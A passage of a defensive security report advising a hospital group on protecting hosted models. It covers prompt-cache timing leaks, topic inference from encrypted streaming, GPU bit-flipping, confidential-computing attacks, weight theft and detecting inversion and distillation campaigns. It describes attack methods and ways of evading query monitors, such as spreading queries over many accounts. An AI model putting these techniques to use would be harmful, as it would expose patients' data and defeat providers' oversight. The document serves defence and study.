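|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | 92.4% → 0.5% | 59.4% → 0% | 68.8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.4% → 1.0% | 34.2% → 0% | 81.8% → 0% |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 6.2% → 0.5% | 0% → 0% | 67.6% → 0% |

The two timing attacks worked better on larger models, which take longer to process an uncached prompt. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) also found larger timing differences with larger models and longer matching prompt openings. The differences were smaller on faster GPUs and almost disappeared on busy servers, where requests spend most of their time waiting.

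Attacks over the internet are harder. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, could not reliably detect one extra matching token on commercial services, so they could not reconstruct prompts. Repeating a guess doesn't help much, because the first attempt caches the guess and makes the second fast whether or not the guess was right. They considered known templates with a few private fields, like the hospital's, an easier target.

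The number of requests needed also limits the attack. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists success rates of 95% to 99% for the attack in *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), at 148 to 306 requests per token. Recovering ten tokens would take 1,480 to 3,060 requests, and the attacker has to finish before the server deletes the stored prompt. OpenAI deletes it after 5 to 60 minutes, according to Pennas and colleagues.

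### Shared caches at commercial providers

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for completely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers. At least five made changes after Gu and colleagues informed them.

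Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI now separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Microsoft's Azure by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. The model server vLLM still shares its cache by default.

An intermediary can undo this separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing in late 2025 between customers who connected directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. Customers who went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did share caches, because OpenRouter used its own credentials for all of them and the providers treated them as one organisation.

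At Groq, every such test produced a cache hit, and the API returned the number of cached tokens, so an attacker wouldn't need to time the responses. At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests matched. Customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider keys had separate caches again.

The hospital group could make the same mistake by sending requests from all its hospitals through one gateway with one key. Staff at one hospital could then test whether someone is a patient at another.

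### Separate caches and what they cost

A server can keep customers' caches separate without dividing its memory into fixed parts. It labels each stored block with a hash of the block's text and all the text before it. If the hash also includes a secret value for each customer, called a salt, the same text gets a different label for each customer. One customer's request then can't match a block that another customer stored, so neither the speed nor the order of answers reveals that block. vLLM added an optional salt after researchers disclosed this leak in 2025.

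The provider loses speed because it has to process a common opening once for each customer. Measurements of the cost vary widely.

| Study | Model | Extra wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 2.3–8.9% |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 8.3–38.9% |
| Yan and Zhang | DeepSeek 14B | 44–46% |

Yan and Zhang's server, running Llama 3 8B under heavy load, handled about 1.6 times as many requests with a shared cache as with separate ones. How much throughput is lost by separating caches depends on how often different users send prompts that begin with the same text. In the three datasets that Chu and colleagues examined, reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%.

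These experiments gave every user a separate cache. The hospital group can let doctors at the same hospital share one, so they still benefit from caching the long instructions that begin every request. The group's slowdown should therefore be near the bottom of the range, or below it. Each hospital should have its own salt, because staff at one have no right to know who is a patient at another.

Other designs try to keep some sharing between customers:

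- **Salting only the private part.** Addagada adds the salt at the point where prompts begin to differ, and estimates that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit. The defence has been tested only in simulation, and the server must know where the private part begins.
- **Sharing only harmless text.** Chu and colleagues keep each block private until software has checked it for personal details. When Pennas and colleagues rebuilt this system, it failed to protect about 3% of prompts with secrets. Among the details it missed was "I pick up insulin weekly".
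- **Isolating an opening after a second user sends it.** This is the approach of Pennas and colleagues. It protected about 96% of prompts with secrets, but an attacker whose first guess is right can still succeed.
- **Delaying answers during an attack.** Yan and Zhang keep the shared cache but slow down answers when someone tries several continuations of one sensitive opening. This cut success to 0.4% or less, and raised the wait in one test from 150 to 418 milliseconds. An ordinary first request kept its normal speed.

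Pennas and colleagues concede that full separation is the only reliable choice for anyone who needs absolute security. For patient data, the savings from sharing hardware don't justify exceptions to full separation.

The group can use Gu's test, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 per run in 2024, to check whether a provider keeps customers separate. It should first run the test within one account, to confirm that the test can detect caching, and then between two accounts that should be separate. It should also check whether the API reports cached tokens.

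### What encrypted traffic reveals

Web encryption hides the contents of a message but adds only a small constant to its length. Many language model services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The sizes of the messages and the time between them therefore depend on the answer.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this at Microsoft on 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions sent once each. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and held back a fifth of the money laundering questions for testing.

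For 17 of the models, the study projected that an observer could find a fifth of the conversations on a target topic with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. The test was too small to establish this. Even if a classifier had wrongly flagged none of the 11,716 background conversations, its true error rate could be about 1 in 3,900. That would mean 2.6 false alarms for every conversation on the topic in the traffic, and about 7% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic. The result still shows that the traffic reveals topics, and the attack improved with more training data.

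McDonald and Bar Or tried three fixes and measured each with a score on which guessing gets about 50% and a perfect classifier gets 100%. Adding random filler to each message lowered the score for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score for OpenAI's version from 98.2% to 94.8%, but removed most of the risk for most other models they tested. Adding fake messages lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic.

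OpenAI and Microsoft added random filler after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them. The researchers think this probably makes current attacks impractical, although a score of 92.9% leaves room for better attacks.

The hospital can avoid most of the problem because a doctor doesn't need to watch a letter appear word by word. The service can send the finished letter in one message, padded to one of a few fixed lengths. An observer would then learn only the letter's approximate length and how long the model took. The face service should pad its replies too, since names differ in length.

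### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. Reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first paper to demonstrate the attack on NVIDIA GPUs, using cards with GDDR6 memory. Flipping bits in a model's weights reduced its accuracy by up to 80%. In the hospital, that could mean misidentified patients. Later attacks also threatened confidentiality by changing the tables that record which memory each program may use. An attacker could then take control of the whole machine.

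NVIDIA recommended error-correcting code (ECC), a memory setting that repairs one flipped bit in a small block and detects two. It stopped these attacks until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to flip far more bits. On an RTX A6000 with ECC off, they caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Across four GPU models, they found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three. When three bits flip, ECC can miscorrect the block, and the GPU may accept corrupted data as valid.

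With ECC on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour. Lin and colleagues also went from an ordinary account to administrator control of the host despite ECC, after about four days of preparation and less than two minutes of attack. The machine had no other customers, so they did not demonstrate this takeover against another tenant.

The method produced no bit flips on the tested GPUs with HBM (the memory in NVIDIA's A100 and H100 server GPUs), GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The hospital should choose one of these and avoid sharing it. ECC is still worth turning on because it stops weaker attacks, though it takes up 6.25% of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10%. The hospital must check that its cloud provider allows this, because the one Lin and colleagues used for three of their GPUs did not.

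OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing, warned its members about GPUThor in August. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November as the release date for the exploit code. The hospital should therefore assume that attackers have the code.

### Evidence of attacks outside laboratories

None of these studies or advisories describes an attack by anyone except researchers. MITRE's record of the NVIDIA container flaw includes a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation, but CISA made it on 18 July 2025, three days after NVIDIA's notice, so it provides little evidence about what happened later.

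Some of the research involved live services. Wiz showed that it could access customer data on commercial platforms, Gu and Fahey detected shared caches at commercial providers, and McDonald and Bar Or recorded traffic from commercial models. The leftover-memory and bit-flipping experiments ran on GPUs that the researchers owned or rented.

The lack of reports is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. A container escape may leave traces on the host, and flipping bits with ECC on often crashes the GPU. But recording encrypted traffic leaves no trace on the server, and a cache test looks much like an ordinary request. The hospital should therefore separate its caches and stop streaming letters without waiting for a confirmed attack, especially since neither change has much downside.

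## Protecting weights and prompts from the host and from theft

Separate caches and virtual machines protect the hospital group from other customers, but not from the cloud company's administrators or an intruder who gains their access. Either could copy the weights and run white-box attacks on the copy, with no query limit and no log for the group to check. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, so the group might not notice the theft.

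### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

The hospital already encrypts the weights file on disk and the doctors' notes on the network. But the server has to decrypt both before a processor can multiply the weights by the numbers that represent the notes. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the prompt, the answer, the key-value cache and the weights are then readable in an ordinary server's memory and on the links between its processors. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can read all of this without breaking any encryption.

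Confidential computing protects data during the calculation itself. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI laboratory, describes most of the steps:

1. **Isolation.** The hospital starts a confidential virtual machine, using a processor feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, and it disables debugging tools that could read the memory.
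2. **Attestation.** The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it has loaded, and signs a report containing it. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A program on the hospital's own premises checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one staff recorded when they built the software. The GPU supplies a report of its own.
3. **Key release.** The weights arrive encrypted. The protected program creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its report. If the report passes, the hospital's key service uses that public key to encrypt the key for the weights, then sends it back. Only the protected program can decrypt it.
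4. **Encrypted traffic to the GPU.** The GPU can't read the protected CPU memory directly. The CPU therefore encrypts weights and prompts, places them in a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts them inside its own protected area.

The doctors' software can also check the report and encrypt each set of notes so that only the protected program can read them. If an ordinary gateway decrypts the notes first, the host can read them there.

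The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. *CloakLM*, a 2026 paper on weight theft, explains that NVIDIA's GPUs control which programs may read their main memory but don't encrypt it, because encryption would add too much delay. A flaw in those access controls would therefore expose the weights.

The cloud company's own key service is the easiest to use, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder with the customer's administrator account could edit its rules to grant themselves the key. The hospital can avoid this risk by running the key service on its own premises, though it then has to check attestation reports correctly itself. It can also keep the service offline except when a server restarts and needs the key.

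A TEE doesn't make the software inside it safe. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes flaws in the inference program, applications that log prompts, side channels and physical attacks. If the hospital loaded a malicious pickle file inside the TEE, the attacker's code would run beside the decrypted weights.

### The cost in speed

Estimates of the slowdown on NVIDIA's recent GPUs range from almost nothing to more than a third.

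| GPU | Work | Throughput lost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Generating text on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Generating text on four or eight GPUs, well configured | About 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Generating text with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
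| B300 | Generating text | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

The B300 figures come from *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which found that the GPU calculated at 99.8% of its normal speed, so nearly all of the loss came from moving data and commands between CPU and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds to send the GPU one piece of work in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. In their simulation, each token required 181 such pieces. Sending them separately made each token take 2.41 times as long, while sending them as one prepared batch added 4%.

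Software changes can therefore recover much of the speed. On the B300, changing one scheduling option closed 57% of the gap, and a redesigned loader cut the loading time of a model with 120 billion weights from 287 seconds to 8.4.

Both pairs of researchers work for companies that develop confidential computing products, and most of the B300 results come from single runs. The hospital should measure throughput on its own model, but even the worst figures are probably acceptable. If a 27% loss of throughput showed up entirely as waiting time, a letter that normally took ten seconds would take about 14.

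### What outsiders can check in deployed services

The hospital can verify its own server because it built the software and knows which measurement to expect. When it sends notes to a commercial model, it can verify only what the provider lets outsiders inspect.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user, not even Apple staff, can see the data, and that the system keeps none of it after sending the answer. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. For any component that could leak user data, the software attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a forged Intel report should not be enough to fool a device. Apple committed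 to publishing all the programs and giving researchers access to live machines, but said the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for its Gemini models. The service uses AMD's TEE for ordinary processors and Google's own hardened design for its TPU chips, with no way for administrators to log in. Google publishes a hash of each server program before it handles requests, but the hash doesn't reveal what the program does. At launch, Google's internal systems checked the servers' attestation reports, and Google promised to let outside experts inspect them later.

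Google also paid the security company NCC Group for 100 person-days of review. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that the design protects well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose user data, for example by authorising a modified server. They considered this unavoidable because whoever designs the hardware can include a way to extract data. The review didn't cover the underlying AMD platform.

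The AI laboratory Cohere sells a confidential service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is meant to prevent both Cohere and the infrastructure provider from reading prompts or answers during inference. An Intel service checks the attestation reports, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Customers therefore don't have to trust Cohere to do the check, but a customer whose server uses Intel's TDX has to trust Intel for both the hardware and the check.

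Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out principles and doesn't describe a running service. One principle useful to any buyer is that the provider should publish its source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Without this, a customer can confirm that a server runs a program with a certain hash but can't tell whether that program matches the published code.

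*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study, describes NVIDIA's GPU protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Yin and Wang found that on B300 servers where customers share the switch that connects the GPUs, a customer's attestation evidence doesn't cover the switch's routing or the software that controls it.

Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, in which a client checked a genuine server and then sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

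### Attacks on the protected hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the TEEs that these services use. Some attacks needed only control of the host's software, which a cloud administrator has. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describe two of them. Others also required someone to fit an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

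| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | What researchers achieved | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Host software, plus an interposer set-up costing under $1,000 | Stole Intel attestation keys; extracted signing keys from an AMD confidential machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Host software | Ran code inside AMD confidential machines | AMD released updates |
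| Fabricked | April 2026 | Host software, including the start-up firmware | Read and changed AMD confidential machines; forged reports | AMD released updates |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Host software, plus a brief visit to fit a $159 interposer | Read Intel confidential machines in the default mode; forged reports | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory, which is that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. By watching those values while Intel's software signed a report, the researchers worked out the signing key. They could then sign a valid report for a program running with no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. A key service that accepted such reports would have released the key to the hospital's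 weights.

DDRop exploits a different gap: the processor can't check whether encrypted memory is up to date. The interposer silently discards chosen writes, leaving the processor to use old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this in *DDRop* to switch another customer's Intel machine into debug mode and read its memory. A stronger optional mode prevents that, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of a machine they launched themselves. The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

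AMD announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and both companies repeated it for DDRop. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption with an update. Excluding physical attacks is awkward for customers who buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the cloud company, whose technicians can reach the racks. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe two other routes to a physical attack, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement.

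An attacker may not need to enter the hospital's data centre, since a key stolen from any genuine machine can sign a false attestation report. The hospital can block this by accepting reports only from particular chips. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a scheme in which the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. The customer then checks that the certificate and the attestation report identify the same chip, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel and AMD have related schemes, although AMD's is mainly for cloud companies.

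This stops someone who attacks a machine they own, but not a technician at the cloud company. The hospital should require proof of who manages each machine, reject reports from machines with outdated firmware, and ask how the company controls and records access to its racks. Confidential computing would then still protect the hospital against most remote intruders and administrators, which is worth a slowdown of a few per cent.

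### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the client can decrypt. Multi-party computation divides the work among several organisations, none of which can read the data unless enough of them cooperate. Either method would remove the need to trust one host or chip maker with readable data.

Both can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature. Anderson and colleagues say that modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks, and that homomorphic encryption is many orders of magnitude too slow for it. Even a slowdown of four orders of magnitude would mean that a letter that now takes ten seconds to generate would take about 28 hours. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also judged homomorphic encryption unready for AI inference. The hospital's face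 classifier is far smaller than a commercial language model, so homomorphic encryption should be closer to practical for it, but a TEE is the practical choice for both services today.

### Guarding the weights file

A TEE protects the weights only while the model runs, so a thief may find it easier to steal a backup or a developer's copy. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

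The hospital should therefore list every copy of the weights and who can read each one. Doctors and most engineers need only the API. The training program has to write the file and the protected server has to decrypt it, but no person needs routine access to a readable copy. Each exception should have a stated reason and an end date. Staff should delete the readable copies left over from training once they have checked the encrypted one.

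Exporting readable weights, changing the rules for releasing the key, and adding a program or chip to the approved list should each require approval from two people. The key service has to enforce this by requiring signatures from two separate hardware keys. If the rule exists only in a policy document, one stolen administrator account is enough to bypass it. Both people also need to see the hash of the program they are approving, or an insider could get a colleague to approve the wrong one.

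The usual scale for judging such measures comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 routine operations by leading state-backed groups. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as a level that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers.

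According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the report, SL4 and SL5 require a TEE that resists physical attacks, encryption keys that never leave it, and audited, signed code inside it. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so today's server processors don't meet the first requirement on their own, and the data centre has to compensate with guards, locks and inspections. These levels are meant for models whose theft could endanger the public. The hospital's most likely attackers are criminals and insiders, so SL3 is a reasonable target.

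### Slowing a theft in progress

The hospital already restricts where its servers may send data. It can also limit how much they send. The minimum time to steal a file through that connection is

time = file size / permitted rate

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 TB. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 MB/s and about 116 days at 100 kB/s, so the lower limit gives staff far longer to notice. The hospital's models are much smaller, so the same limits protect them less. The sizes below are plausible examples.

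| File | Size | At 10 MB/s | At 100 kB/s | At 20 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial model | 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days | 137 years |
| Letters model, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 2.2 years |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 4 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 200 days |
| Face classifier, 60 million weights | 240 MB | 24 seconds | 40 minutes | 12 days |
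| Add-on from fine-tuning | 50 MB | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 2.5 days |

The last row applies if the group left an open model unchanged and trained only a small set of extra weights. Anyone can download the open model, so a thief needs to steal only the extra weights, which hold whatever information they retained from the discharge letters.

A daily limit suits the letters service better than a limit per second. If doctors request 1,000 letters a day and the server pads each to 8 kB, the answers total 8 MB, so a limit of 20 MB allows for busier days. A separate network device has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a limit set there. Backups and disk copies made through the cloud company's management tools don't pass through that device, so the access list and two-person approval have to protect them.

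The limit must still let through every permitted answer, including a letter that contains memorised text. None of the protections against the host or theft reduces this leakage, because a model in a TEE gives a public user the same answers as one on an ordinary server.

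## Logging requests and detecting attacks

The safeguards described so far still let an authorised user send permitted queries for as long as the limits allow. The hospital group needs a log of each account's queries to notice when someone is using them to reconstruct a face or extract a letter. It also needs a log of activity on its machines, because an intruder may never send a query. The query log can reveal as much about patients as the training data does, so the group has to choose what to leave out of it.

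### What to record

| Route | Record | Possible sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Account, device, network address and time | Several accounts that act in step; use outside a shift |
| Answers | Input, or a fingerprint of it | The same opening of a letter, sent many times |
| Answers | Output | One person's name, again and again; a record number that the doctor's notes didn't contain |
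| Answers | Top score, even if the API doesn't return it | A score for one name that climbs from query to query |
| Answers | Similarity to earlier queries | A long run of photographs that differ only slightly |
| Machines | Program starts | The inference server opens a command shell |
| Machines | Credential use | The inference server's key turns up on another machine |
| Machines | Configuration changes | A new open port; a new rule for releasing the weights key; logging switched off |
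| Machines | Outbound traffic, with destination and volume | Blocked connections; a steady flow to an unfamiliar storage account |

Attacks on machines are easier to spot because a production inference server should only load one weights file, answer requests and write logs. If it opens a command shell, either an engineer has broken the rules or someone has exploited a flaw in the software, and staff need to know in either case.

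No single log records every event that could indicate an attack. Databricks' *Best practices for security, compliance, and privacy* recommends detailed audit logs, Amazon's CloudTrail, and inference tables. CloudTrail records management actions in a cloud account, so it could show an administrator copying a disk, which an inference table would not. Inference tables store a model's requests and answers, so they could show a nurse's account sending 5,000 photographs, which CloudTrail would not record.

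Each server should send its events immediately to a separate machine, where it can add entries but not change or delete them. Otherwise an intruder who controls the server can erase the evidence.

### Why an inversion query looks like normal use

Attacks that search inside an image generator send plausible faces, so a filter that rejects noise-like images wouldn't stop them. Each request from Kahla's label-only attack contains one face and gets one name back, just like a request from a nurse's tablet.

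Membership inference can be even harder to notice. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide to AI security, describes an attacker who feeds a person's data into the model and looks at the details of the output. This may take only one query per photograph, leaving no pattern to find.

An attacker may need only a dozen or so attempts to extract the easiest letters, which is hard to tell apart from normal use because a doctor who dislikes a draft might also ask for a new one several times. Monitoring is useful against attacks that need hundreds or thousands of queries, but the release tests have to catch the leaks that need only a few.

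### Tests on the pattern of queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) designed *PRADA*, an early detector, to catch people copying a model by training an imitation on its answers. It measures the distances between a client's queries and raises an alarm if those distances don't follow a bell curve, on the assumption that they do in honest use.

Copying attacks of the time broke that pattern. One made each new image by changing the pixels of an earlier one by a tenth of their range, so the distances between new images and their originals were almost all the same and formed a spike instead of a bell curve. PRADA detected all the earlier copying attacks that Juuti and colleagues tested and raised no false alarms.

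Later attacks evaded PRADA by choosing different queries. *ES Attack* (2020) describes one that generates its own images, starting from random noise. PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images checked, apparently because they were too close together. It also responded too slowly for use in a hosted service.

*D-ADD* (2025) examines attackers who copy a model by sending it ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection. It tests mixtures in which 10% to 30% of the pictures resemble the model's training data, and concludes that PRADA is too insensitive to catch this kind of copying.

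These results matter to the hospital because Nguyen's inversion attack begins by building an imitation of the classifier. Building it takes millions of queries, so counting each account's queries would reveal the attack unless the attacker spread them across a great many accounts.

A more direct test for inversion compares each photograph with recent ones. A face network turns the photograph into a vector, and a program counts the vectors from the past day that lie very close to it. Kahla's attack sends 32 slightly different faces at each step, so many of its queries should have dozens of close neighbours, while a nurse who retakes a blurred picture produces two or three. An ordinary file hash can't detect similar photographs, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash.

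An attacker can hide the pattern by spreading the 32 queries over 32 accounts, so the program should compare photographs across all accounts. Mixing in unrelated photographs doesn't help the attacker much, because the similar ones are still close to each other. Taking larger steps might help, but it would make the reconstruction somewhat worse.

Two other tests don't need the photographs at all:

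- **Names.** Reconstructing one person's face takes thousands of answers, many of which return her name. A nurse on a ward with 30 patients should mostly get those 30 names. An account that keeps getting the name of someone who isn't on the ward deserves a look, even if it sends only 40 queries a day.
- **Unused letters.** Doctors normally file the letters they generate. An account that generates 500 letters and files three is doing something else.

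The group can measure its detection rate by using test accounts to run the attacks from its release tests against the live service. It should then tell the testers how the detectors work and ask them to evade detection, because the first result will overstate the detection rate for attackers who adapt.

### Linked accounts and the copying campaigns of 2026

An attacker with many accounts can keep each one below every detection threshold. Defenders respond by looking for groups of accounts that share a payment method, network address, device or prompt, or are active at the same times. The hospital has no payment methods to compare, but it knows which devices it owns and who is on shift.

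The best public evidence on linking accounts comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several large model theft campaigns that used distillation, and these show what monitoring can catch. They provide no evidence of how often anyone attempts inversion, because the copiers wanted the models' abilities, not records from the training data.

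Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns that it attributed to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A typical prompt told the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That prompt is harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

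Reports in September gave larger figures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* covers a second Moonshot campaign, which passed requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the numbers for an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. The last column shows traffic per account.

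| Campaign | Traffic | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Anthropic) | More than 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba (The Straits Times) | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, and 151 million from May to July | More than 3,500 | About 850 a day at the peak |
| Moonshot, relayed requests (The Free Press Journal) | Nearly 300,000 requests in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 a day |
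| Hidden reasoning at OpenAI (The Tribune) | 16,000 requests in two days | More than 4,000 | About 2 a day |

A sensible per-account limit would not stop someone who sends two requests a day. OpenAI found a shared pattern in the prompts used in a model-distillation campaign and traced related patterns to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to the first week of July, so the campaign lasted about three weeks or slightly longer.

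Inversion needs far less traffic than these campaigns generated. Someone with 4,000 accounts could run Li's 3,500-query attack on a face by sending at most one query from each account. A company that lets anyone sign up therefore has to link accounts by the content of their queries. The hospital ties each account to an employee, so an attack from 4,000 accounts is very unlikely there.

Providers often detected copiers after they had collected a lot of data. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign had produced more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

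The copiers also tried to defeat account linking. One proxy network, which resold access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing banned ones, and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Lawfare reports that middlemen forge identity documents and, if that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people who can pass checks in person.

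*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes further evasion, in which the companies spread their requests over several providers and switched routes automatically when one blocked them. The agencies advise providers to compare records with each other and watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

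Some model copying never appears as an attack in a provider's logs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI say newer safeguards work much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these safeguards reduce the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers that adapted to the defences recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra, and in 0.2% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The OpenAI figures measure how well the model and its filters block an attack, not how well the company detects attackers.

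All these numbers come from the targeted companies, and the number of campaigns they missed is unknown. Responsibility for the attacks is also partly disputed. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI linked a core of the July activity to Moonshot but didn't know whether one actor was behind all of it. The article also reports that Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The scale and coordination are still good evidence that linking accounts finds attacks that limits on single accounts would miss.

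### Nine real alerts among a hundred false ones

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has N accounts, of which a belong to attackers. If the detector catches a share d of the attackers and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then

share of alerts that are real = d·a / (d·a + f·(N − a))

If 10 of a service's 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags nine of the 10 attackers and about 100 legitimate accounts. Only about one alert in 12 leads to an attacker. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, staff spend about 55 hours to find the nine attackers.

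Even with a good false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, a classifier can wrongly block many requests on a large service. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports a rate below 0.1% for a classifier that Anthropic uses to block extraction attempts. If that rate is per request, a service with 10 million honest requests a day could block up to 10,000 of them.

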